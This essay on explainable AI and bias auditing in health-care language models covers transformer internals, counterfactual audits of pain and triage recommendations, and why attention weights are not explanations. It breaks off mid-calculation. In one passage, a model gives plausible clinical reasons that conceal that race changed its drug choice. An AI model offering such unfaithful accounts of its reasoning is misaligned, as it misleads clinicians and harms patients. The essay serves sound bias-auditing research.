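# Explainable AI for Detecting Bias in Health-Care Generative Models

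## How a generative model reaches a clinical answer, and where bias can enter

Explainable AI research tries to show people how an AI system arrived at its output. In medicine, much of the interest now concerns generative models, which produce text or images by sampling from a learned probability distribution. These models draft clinical notes, answer patients' questions and suggest diagnoses, and their output can change with a patient's race or sex even when the medical facts stay the same. Many writers on medical AI think the way to find such bias is to explain the model's internal steps. How far they are right depends on what those steps are and how well anyone can explain them.

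In an invented case, a 45-year-old man has fallen from a ladder. The emergency note records a closed fracture of the left forearm, pain of 8 out of 10, no allergies and no regular medicines, and it ends with the words "Recommended pain relief:". A doctor gives a language model, which is a generative model for text, two versions of the note that differ only in one word, describing the man as either white or Black. The model outputs morphine for the white patient and acetaminophen, a much weaker drug, for the Black patient. Because these models select their words partly at random, the doctor then runs each version 200 times. The model outputs morphine in 140 runs (70%) for the white patient and 80 runs (40%) for the Black patient, and acetaminophen in all the others.

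### From the note to the answer

*Generative AI in Medicine* (Shanmugam, Agrawal et al., 2024) contrasts generative models with predictive ones. A predictive model takes a clinical note and returns a label, such as whether the note indicates cancer. A generative model captures the distribution of the notes themselves, so it can produce new ones. Most image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. Language models predict the next word by assigning a probability to every possible word, given the words so far.

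Most language models are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the "decoder-only" transformer as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. This design has a single stack of layers in which each position in the text draws only on itself and earlier positions. The paper adds that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the account below is an informed assumption for some products.

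The software first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. If "white" and "Black" are one token each, the two versions of the note initially differ in only one vector. The model computes its answer at the last position, the colon after "relief". In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so the race word can affect the model's choice of drug only if attention carries information from that word to the colon.

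Vaswani and colleagues define attention by this formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables with one row per token position. The model multiplies each position's current vector by three learned matrices to get its query, key and value. The product $QK^{\mathsf T}$ (the $\mathsf T$ means that the rows and columns of $K$ are swapped) scores how well each query matches each key. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each key, stops the scores from growing large merely because the vectors are long. For each position, softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ gives each position an average of the value vectors, weighted by its attention weights. A decoder-only model also sets the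 scores for later positions to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights zero.

If the last position's scores for "Black", "pain" and "forearm" are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no other tokens, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of the average then comes from the race word's position, but the weight doesn't show what information that two thirds contains. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that different matrices determine where a head takes information from and what information it moves. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer; the original transformer had eight.) Information may also move indirectly, from "Black" to "man" in an early layer and from "man" to the final colon in a later one. The last position could then give the race word almost no weight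 and still receive information from it, which is one reason to be wary of attention maps as explanations.

After attention, each layer applies a small feed-forward network, or MLP, to every position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the position's vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are learned matrices, and $g$ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. On a common reading, which Ferrando and colleagues set out, each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ acts as a pattern detector and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the network adds when the pattern is present. So once attention has brought "Black" and "pain" together at one position, an MLP could respond to the combination.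 No programmer would have had to write such a rule.

Each layer adds its results to what was there before. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024),

$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{l}$ is the MLP output. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate across layers and positions, and whatever one layer adds remains there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream is therefore a convenient place to inspect the model, though a crowded one. Elhage and colleagues put its width at tens of thousands of numbers in large models, and GPT-3, a model from 2020, already had 96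 layers writing to it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two answers' logits determines their odds, so the probability of morphine divided by that of acetaminophen equals $e$ raised to the power of morphine's logit minus acetaminophen's. If we treat each drug name as a single token, rates of 70% for morphine and 30% for acetaminophen for the white patient correspond to a logit difference of about 0.85, and rates of 40% and 60% for the Black patient correspond to about −0.41. Changing the race word shifts the difference by roughly 1.25.

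Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits are a sum of contributions from every attention head, every MLP and the original token vector, so in principle a researcher can identify which components produced that 1.25. But the sum counts only direct contributions, and an early head may matter mainly through its effect on later layers, so the breakdown gives only a partial answer.

The software now draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Because the same note can yield different answers on different runs, a single pair of outputs is weak evidence of bias. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues, 2026) both raise the problem of varying answers. The rule for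 selecting tokens can also magnify a bias. If the hospital's software always took the most probable token instead of drawing at random, the white patient in the example would get morphine every time and the Black patient never would.

### Answering and training are separate histories

None of the steps in that walk-through changed the learned matrices. Their entries are the model's parameters, which normally stay fixed while the model answers. The activations, the numbers the model computes along the way, change from one note to the next. The computation from input to output, with the parameters fixed, is called a forward pass.

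Parameters change in training. The developer shows the model text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. The basic rule is gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t)$$

The symbol $\theta_t$ is the set of all parameters after $t$ updates. The loss $L$ measures error on a batch of examples. For language models, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how quickly the loss changes as each parameter increases. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the opposite direction from its gradient, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. A parameter of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.498.

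Each update is tiny, and training makes many of them. Vaswani and colleagues used Adam, a refinement of this rule, to update their base translation model 100,000 times, each time on a batch of about 25,000 source-language tokens and 25,000 target-language tokens. Shanmugam and colleagues describe three phases of training for today's language models: pre-training on a large body of internet text, fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses, and a last phase in which people choose which of two responses they prefer. Suppose the pre-training text includes records in which clinicians gave Black patients weaker drugs for fractures. Predicting those records well means raising the probability of "acetaminophen" after similar words, and gradient descent will push the parameters in that direction just as it pushes them towards correct grammar.

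A model's behaviour depends on the input every time it runs, but its parameters change only with further training, which developers do between versions and some adaptive systems do in service. Writers on medical AI sometimes blur this distinction. Mesinovic and colleagues, for example, say that regulators have struggled with deep-learning tools partly because the tools can adjust "their parameters or behaviour" to the input data. Gradients can add to the confusion because some explanation methods compute them while a model answers, as training also does to update parameters. These methods take the gradient with respect to the input, to estimate which words the output is sensitive to, and leave the parameters unchanged.

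Explaining the "intermediate steps" behind the acetaminophen answer could mean explaining either the forward pass or the training. Explaining the forward pass means tracing where information from the race word went and which components turned it into a lower score for morphine. Researchers study this by recording activations, altering them and running the note again. Explaining the training means finding which examples, through which updates, led the model to treat the two notes differently. This requires access to the training data and often to saved copies of the model, and researchers usually have to settle for influence estimates, which approximate how much an example changed the model's behaviour. Even a full map of the forward pass would not identify the training records responsible, and finding suspicious records would not show that they affected this patient's answer.

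Hospitals that buy a model seldom have the materials for either inquiry. Shanmugam and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which widely used generative models scored an average of 37 on 100 transparency indicators. By May 2024, the average had risen to 58.

Bias can enter before the model receives any input. Omidi and colleagues report a study in which five commercial speech-recognition systems had average word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Those systems are not clinical language models, but a tool that drafts notes from recorded consultations needs speech recognition, and even a model that treated every transcript alike would work from less accurate ones for Black patients. Reviews most often mention skewed medical data as the source of bias, and *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* warns that models tend to amplify such skews as well as learn them.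 The people who rate responses in the last phase of training can also add their own preferences. The remedy depends on where the bias entered, because re-weighting the training data does not correct a faulty transcript.

### What counts as bias

Bias in a clinical model is a difference in output that is tied to a patient's group and not justified by the clinical facts. Both the tie to the group and the lack of clinical justification are hard to establish.

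Researchers look for the difference in two ways. They can measure a group disparity by comparing groups of real patients, for instance the shares of Black and white patients with fractures who get a recommendation for morphine. They can also run a counterfactual audit by taking one case and changing only the stated group, as the doctor did with the forearm note. If $Y$ is the output, $G$ the group and $x$ the rest of the note, the group disparity is $E[Y\mid G=a]-E[Y\mid G=b]$, a difference between averages over different people, while the audit measures $Y(x,a)-Y(x,b)$, with $x$ kept the same.

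A comparison of group outcomes and a counterfactual audit can disagree. A model might recommend morphine whenever the recorded pain score is 7 or more, without using race. If nurses have recorded lower scores for Black patients in equal pain, perhaps 60 of 100 white patients reach the threshold and only 45 of 100 Black patients do. Swapping the race word in the notes would not change this disparity of 15 percentage points. Conversely, a model that favours young Black men and disfavours old ones may show equal totals across racial groups while giving many patients the wrong answer because of race. A counterfactual audit also leaves proxies in place. A proxy is information, such as a name, a preferred language or a home address, that lets a model infer the group even after "Black" is deleted from the note.

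Some differences in a model's output between groups of patients are justified. Prostate cancer is a possible cause when an older man has trouble urinating, but not for most women, so the output should change with sex in that case. Strictly, the relevant fact is whether the patient has a prostate, and most transgender women do. It is harder to judge whether a difference by race is justified. In the United States, Black men develop prostate cancer more often than white men, so a higher risk estimate for a Black man may reflect the epidemiology, but doctors disagree about when race is an acceptable stand-in for the causes behind such figures. There is no comparable reason to vary pain relief for a broken forearm, so patients with the same fracture, pain score and allergies should get the same drug.

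An audit would register a change in output in all of these cases, and a method that scores how much each part of the input contributed very likely would too. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for judging explanations in clinical decision support, suggests that a disproportionately high importance for race or gender could indicate a biased model. Deciding what is disproportionate requires medical knowledge, because an importance score doesn't show how large it should have been. Sex, for example, should be extremely important for prostate cancer. *Sex and gender differences and biases in artificial intelligence* gives explanation the more modest and, it seems, more defensible role of helping to justify recommendations that properly differ by sex and to catch mistaken ones.

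### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is an account of what produced an output, in terms a person can follow. Medical writers agree on little beyond that. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reserve "explainability" for methods whose explanations physicians can understand and "interpretability" for how clear the model's inner functioning is. *From principles to practice* proposes that explainability for generative AI should often mean traceability, with each statement linked to a clinical record or retrieved document that the user can check. Traceability is sensible for a drafted note, but it would do little to expose bias in the case of the man with the broken arm. A genuine guideline could support either drug, so the link would not show that his race had changed the choice.

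*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the distinction that matters most for bias, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's output. It can be either without being the other. Suppose the doctor asks for reasons, and the model answers that the white patient's severe fracture pain warrants an opioid, but that the Black patient's treatment should begin with the safest effective drug. Either reason would sound acceptable to other doctors. But neither mentions race, which is what changed the answer, so both are unfaithful as explanations of the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and a doctor given these two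 reasons is in much the same position.

They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users perform better with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. To show this, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting is designed to have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

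Health-care proposals do not always distinguish faithful explanations from medically correct ones. Mesinovic and colleagues give an example of a faithfulness metric that checks whether a model's reasons for recommending a blood-pressure drug agree with clinical guidelines. This check is useful, but it measures whether the reasons are medically sound. A model could cite the guideline correctly and still have chosen the drug for other reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against judging faithfulness by outside standards of correctness, because a method should be able to explain wrong outputs as well as right ones.

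They would have researchers measure how faithful a method's explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, and ask whether that is faithful enough for the intended use. They do not require perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simple enough to follow leaves something out, and somebody will always find an input on which it fails. For the forearm note, the standard is fairly clear. The explanation should show that the race word changed the recommendation when it did, and should not attribute the recommendation to that word when it did not.

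### The argument for requiring explanations

Recent medical reviews state the case for explanation with some force. Barbosa and colleagues write that a justification of a model's outcomes is "the best way to determine if the outputs are unfairly discriminatory". Mesinovic and colleagues hold that for language models in health care "explainability must be a requirement". Omidi and colleagues, writing about dementia care, say that explainability aids the detection of bias because it reveals which features influence predictions. Few of these authors set the reasoning out in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

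1. Bias arises in the internal steps of the model.
2. Tests that look only at outputs can miss it.
3. Explanations reveal the internal steps faithfully.
4. Someone, whether a clinician, a developer or a regulator, can act on what the explanations reveal.
5. Therefore health services should require explanations of generative models.

Bias arises in a model's internal steps almost by definition, because every output, fair or unfair, comes from some computation. But the cause may lie in the data the model receives, such as a bad transcript or an understated pain score, which the model then handles the same way for everyone.

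The reviews warn that explanations may not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer. Omidi and colleagues caution that attention maps do not provide causal explanations and may mislead. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* makes the same point about attention and adds that a language model's written reasons can be fluent yet unfaithful. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* also warns against relying on written reasoning and recommends methods that score the input features instead. Barbosa and colleagues list limited fidelity among the drawbacks of the whole field. A requirement for explanations that does not specify the method or how faithful it must be could be met by any of the techniques these papers warn about.

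*Beyond explainability* argues that even a perfectly clear account of why a model ranked one population above another would not make the ranking fair, and that explanations can give users false confidence. Developers who find a bias may also be unable to remove it cleanly. *Addressing 6 challenges in generative AI for digital health* notes that re-weighting data to help an under-represented group can make the model perform worse for others.

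The argument for requiring explanations depends most on the claim that output tests can miss bias. That claim is surely correct, but it is not enough to support a requirement. The argument needs something closer to the claim that explanations find bias that no practical output test would find. Shanmugam and colleagues say that a model's reliance on spurious features is difficult to identify without knowing which features it uses. But they also count rigorous evaluation across many settings as a way to address the problem when nobody can explain the model.

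Barbosa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a study by Zech and colleagues of a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The classifier is not a generative model, and the study did not examine race or sex. Trained on scans from two hospital systems, the classifier reached an area under the curve of 0.931 on scans from those same systems, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.815 on scans from a third. Zech and colleagues suspected that it had relied on signs of which hospital and department a scan came from, since pneumonia was more common in some than in others. A second model could indeed identify a scan's hospital system with more than 99.9% accuracy. The good score on the first two systems had hidden this shortcut, and testing on patients from the third revealed it without anyone having to explain the classifier's internal steps.

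## Audits that change only the patient's description

The doctor who changed "white" to "Black" in the forearm note ran a small counterfactual audit. Economists used this design on employers long before anyone used it on language models. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that otherwise identical résumés drew more call-backs with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. They didn't need to know what the employers were thinking, and an auditor of a clinical model likewise only needs to send it notes and record its answers.

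### How an audit works

The auditor chooses a case in which the descriptor should not matter, such as a broken forearm, and makes one copy of the note for each group, changing only the descriptor. Because answers vary between runs, the auditor runs every copy many times with the same model, prompt and settings. The flip rate is how often the output differs between copies, and the noise floor is how often it differs between runs of the same copy.

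In the forearm example, the morphine rates were 70% for the white patient and 40% for the Black patient, so if the auditor pairs the runs at random, the two answers differ in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of pairs. But two runs of the white patient's note differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs, and two runs of the Black patient's note differ in 48%, so the noise floor averages 45%. The swap adds only 9 percentage points. If the two versions have rates $p$ and $q$, the excess over the noise floor is always the square of the gap between them:

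$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

A 5-point gap in morphine rates would add only a quarter of a point to the flip rate, which few audits could detect. The direction of the flips is more informative. In 42% of the pairs only the white patient gets morphine, and in 12% only the Black patient does. The difference is 30 points, which equals the gap in morphine rates, because random flips are equally common in both directions and cancel out.

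With 200 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 21 to 39 points. With ten runs of each, it would extend about 42 points either side of the estimate, so the auditor could not rule out that race made no difference. Even thousands of runs would cover only this one note, so a general claim about how the model treats Black patients needs many cases.

### Audits of diagnosis and pain treatment

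An early evaluation of GPT-4 by Zack and colleagues (2024) covered medical education, diagnostic reasoning, care plans and judgements about patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that GPT-4's descriptions of typical patients relied on stereotypes and did not reproduce the real demographic spread of medical conditions. Asking a model to invent a patient shows which groups it associates with a disease, but not how it would treat a patient whose details are already given.

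Omar and colleagues (2025) ran a large audit of this kind, with nine models, 1,000 emergency cases (half of them real), 32 demographic variations and 1.7 million outputs. Young and Matthews (2026), who report these figures in *EQUITRIAGE*, call it the largest of its kind. According to the summary in *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), the models tended to recommend more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients, so bias in a clinical model can mean too much care as well as too little.

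Exam questions are easier to score because each has one correct answer. MedEqualQA changes the patient's pronouns in about 69,000 medical questions, mainly to test whether a model's written reasoning stays stable. FairMedQA varies the patient's race, sex and socioeconomic status in 801 questions from the US medical licensing exam, producing 4,806 versions. Across twelve models, accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

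*AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition of FairMedQA, compared its dataset with an older one that changed only one attribute. GPT-4o's accuracy for white and Black patients differed by 4.2 points on the older dataset and 18.7 points on AMQA. For AMQA, one language model wrote descriptions meant to provoke bias, and another checked whether they changed a smaller model's answers. The first model could rewrite unsuccessful descriptions up to twice. The 18.7-point gap therefore shows how much provocative descriptions can affect accuracy and is not an estimate of the rate of bias in ordinary notes. The descriptions also add details about the patient's background, so race alone may not have caused the difference.

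*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of 150 exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. The study compared these answers with answers to the questions without the phrase, so some may have changed because of the extra text rather than the race or sex it mentioned. Comparing the Black and white versions directly would have avoided this problem. The method could also put "A 45-year-old" at the start of a case about a newborn.

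The pain audit by Young and Matthews comes closest to the forearm example. In November 2026 they collected answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models and several others. The main study covered 17 models in 24 configurations (combinations of a model and its settings) and produced 58,080 responses. Fifty of the cases came from Q-Pain, a set that a clinician wrote for a 2021 audit of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and six were new. Young and Matthews varied the patient in each case across four races and two sexes, which they either stated or suggested with a name. They compared every version with the one in which the patient was a white man.

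Q-Pain reported significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, no group's average pain rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.17 points out of 10. The opioid results were less precise, and the largest difference in how often a model offered the drug was 10 percentage points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. The 30-point racial gap in the forearm example is thus much larger than any this audit found in current models. However, the cases were fairly easy. Q-Pain's expert recommended an opioid in all 50, so they could not show whether models withhold opioids fairly when withholding is right.

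Changing the patient's identity altered the answers about as often as repeating the same prompt did, with a median excess of half a percentage point. By the formula above, even a 7-point gap between patients in a yes-or-no decision would raise the rate of changed answers by only that much, so the comparisons of average ratings and prescribing rates are stronger evidence. Answers varied far more between models than between patients. For the white man, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%.

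In a pilot, when the notes stated the patient's own pain score, the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of responses. The forearm note gives a score of 8 out of 10, so it would be a poor test of whether race affects pain ratings, though it could still show a difference in the choice of drug.

### Triage audits point in different directions

Triage staff in many American emergency departments rate how urgently each patient needs care on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews used real records from a Boston hospital to build 9,346 pairs of notes that differed in the patient's gender and first name. They switched off the random selection of words, but models on commercial services can still vary their answers. The net shift in the table is the share of pairs in which the model rated the woman less urgent minus the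 share in which it rated the man less urgent, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net shift against women | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points | 4.8% |
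| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Nemotron-3-Super has by far the highest flip rate, but much of it is probably noise. Without name, age and gender, the two notes in each pair should be identical, yet the model still gave different answers for 63.5% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped about as often without these details as with them, so its flip rate alone is no evidence of bias. The direction of its flips is much better evidence, because the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 without the details. Young and Matthews measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, at 0.4%, so nearly all of that model's flips seem to come from the description.

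DeepSeek-V3.1's bias was strongest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Comparing group totals would not have shown this, because the shares of women and men that the model placed in the two most urgent levels differed by 2.4 percentage points, below the 5-point limit that Young and Matthews had set in advance.

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, found much larger gaps with a single set of symptoms: persistent headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances. In 30 runs per condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 97% of young men but only 7% of young women to the emergency room. The figures were 67% and 7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65 the gap disappeared in all three models. In EQUITRIAGE, by contrast, Gemini-3-Flash rated women less urgent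 mainly above age 45, and most strongly from 65.

The symptoms may account for this contrast. Wong's models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, raised pressure inside the skull linked to women of childbearing age, and to send them to an ordinary appointment. For the men, they kept a tumour or other mass among the possibilities. Epidemiology may justify a different leading diagnosis for women, but Wong argues that it should not lower the urgency, since the models rated the women's symptoms about as severe as the men's.

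Because none of these results shows which patient needed care first, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) tied their audit to what later happened to patients. Using records from two American medical centres, they paired people who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models chose whom to see first and the researchers then changed a single detail, in 221,556 tests altogether. A change is harmful if it lowers the priority of the patient who is about to get worse.

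According to the summary in the pain audit by Young and Matthews, psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent visits and age all caused harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not. UT Southwestern's press release, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), likens the problem to the stigma that affects human triage. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, a single stigmatising sentence also shifted the decisions of nine models, often towards less aggressive care.

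Wang and colleagues found a racial difference that favoured Black patients. They gave 120 real emergency cases to teams made up of five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, then read one another's answers over two rounds, and a final step produced the team's decision. The study tested five models with four patterns of communication, and all 20 combinations rated Black patients more urgent on average, by about 0.02 to 0.07 levels. The largest gap is equivalent to moving seven patients in every 100 up by one level. The difference existed before any discussion. In 1,440 comparisons of Llama's initial answers, the Black patient was rated more urgent 99 times and the white patient 11 times.

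Wang and colleagues count this shift as a harm because it allocates limited emergency capacity according to a label and exposes people to unnecessary tests, although it could be seen as a correction for human staff having given Black patients lower urgency than comparable white patients. Their result is fairly close to that of the pain audit, as both found small shifts towards more care for Black patients. The two seem to conflict because Wang and colleagues relied on the consistency of the direction across models, while Young and Matthews tested whether each difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

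### Why audits disagree

Different cues for the same group can produce different results. In the pain audit, when names signalled the patient's group, Gemma 3 12B at first seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. But Young and Matthews had used two names per group, and the difference came almost entirely from one of the white men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only name for white men, they could have mistaken an effect specific to that name for racial bias. Outside medicine, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts and found that conclusions about bias varied in both size and direction with the cue.

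Follow-up tests in EQUITRIAGE separated the effect of the patient's name from that of the gender word. For DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender word still produced 1.57 flips against women for each flip against men, while replacing the name with another of the same gender and race produced a ratio of 1.02. For Gemini-3-Flash, changing only the gender word produced no preference either way, and the bias against women appeared only when the name changed too. The Gemini comparison is less controlled because Young and Matthews ran its follow-up tests through a different provider.

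The prompt also affects the results. Telling a model to ignore demographics raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Some of this rise may be noise, since Young and Matthews did not run identical notes twice under that prompt. In the team experiments, asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the racial gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team. The way a model is served can also change its advice. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than in a compressed copy on a local machine, although the racial differences did not change detectably. An audit is therefore evidence about the configuration tested, and a hospital using a different one would need to repeat the audit.

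The form of the question may also explain some of the disagreement between the triage studies. Wang and colleagues had models rate one patient at a time, as in EQUITRIAGE, while Jarrett and colleagues had them choose between two patients. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) compared ratings with rankings in hiring, lending and medical triage, and found that the question format could matter as much as the demographic differences they were looking for.

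Free-text answers need human judges, who may disagree about what counts as bias. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians reported bias in 12.7% of paired answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2, and health equity experts reported it in 18.3% for the same set of questions, though the margins of error overlap. The equity experts were also more likely to think that the ideal answers for the two patients in a pair should differ, a disagreement that more runs of the model would not settle.

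### What an audit can establish without an explanation

If two notes differ in one word and a model's answers to them differ by more than chance would explain, the word caused the difference. An auditor can show this even for a commercial model whose parameters are secret. The test is also cheap, and Young and Matthews paid a total of $14.68 for their responses from commercial services.

Audits can also test repairs. Removing race only from the text read at the team's final step did not help, because the copies had already assigned different triage levels based on it. When Wang and colleagues removed race from the notes that every copy read, the gap had to be zero, and accuracy hardly changed. This repair didn't require explaining how race had affected the model.

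An audit can't find bias related to an attribute that nobody thought to change. The models that Jarrett and colleagues tested would have passed an audit of race alone, despite the harm linked to homelessness and psychiatric history. Bias can also depend on a combination of attributes. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, looked for triage biases that depend on sex and race together. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations. Running each one 20 times on 50 cases would take about a million responses and cost roughly $400 at the average price in the pain audit. For short notes, choosing the right attributes is a bigger obstacle than paying for the runs.

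An audit of final decisions can also miss a difference that appears earlier, during the discussion. In one kind of team, Wang and colleagues found ten cases where the gap between the sexes in imaging recommendations changed during the discussion. It shifted towards male patients in all ten, but the shift had disappeared by the final decision. Such a shift would matter if a doctor read the discussion. An auditor could find it by comparing the messages that the copies exchanged, without examining the numbers inside the model.

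A model that relies on proxies for race elsewhere in the text could pass an audit that swaps only the race word. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes. Predictive models could still identify the patients' self-reported race from the remaining text, although human experts could not do so accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the redacted notes could still reproduce existing bias in treatment.

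Auditors can test the proxies they know about. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32, each with a positive and a negative wording, though some were clinically relevant and could properly affect triage. But if human experts can't tell which phrases reveal a patient's race, an auditor won't know which phrases to swap. Comparing outcomes for real groups of patients could still expose a disparity, but it wouldn't show whether inferred race was responsible. These limits are probably the best argument for looking inside the model, where researchers can search for a representation of the patient's race even if the note never states it.

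Audits also leave the cause of a difference uncertain. Young and Matthews suggest that the small shifts in favour of Black patients may come from training models to be careful about race, but they did not test this. A developer would need to know which cause is responsible, because correcting that training is a different task from correcting biased medical records. Further swaps can help narrow the possibilities. In Wong's case, an auditor could state the same diagnosis in the man's and the woman's notes and run them again. If the women still went to the emergency room less often, the difference in diagnosis could not fully explain the gap.

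## What attention weights show about a prediction

An audit can show that the word "Black" changed the drug recommended in the forearm note, but it can't show how. Attention is the only route from that word to the final colon, so the attention weights are an obvious place to look. They also look like an explanation, because every token gets a weight and the model computes the weights while producing its answer. A developer can shade each word of the note by its weight, and a doctor who sees a dark "Black" and a pale "8 out of 10" will probably conclude that race affected the recommendation more than pain did.

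Researchers have often treated attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. Li and colleagues, for example, called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models" in a 2016 paper quoted in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo et al. (2025) built a system that classifies biomedical articles and highlights words by attention, then asked users whether the highlighting helped. Such a study doesn't test whether the highlighting is faithful to how the model reached its prediction.

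### Why a weight is not a contribution

A token's contribution also depends on its value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. If $f(x_j)$ is short, the token adds little even with a large weight.

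Suppose the colon at the end of the forearm note draws on only two tokens, "Black" with a weight of 0.8 and "pain" with a weight of 0.2. Their transformed vectors are (0.3, 0.4) and (3, 4), which have lengths of 0.5 and 5. The head's output is then

$$0.8\,(0.3,\,0.4)+0.2\,(3,\,4)=(0.24,\,0.32)+(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.84,\,1.12)$$

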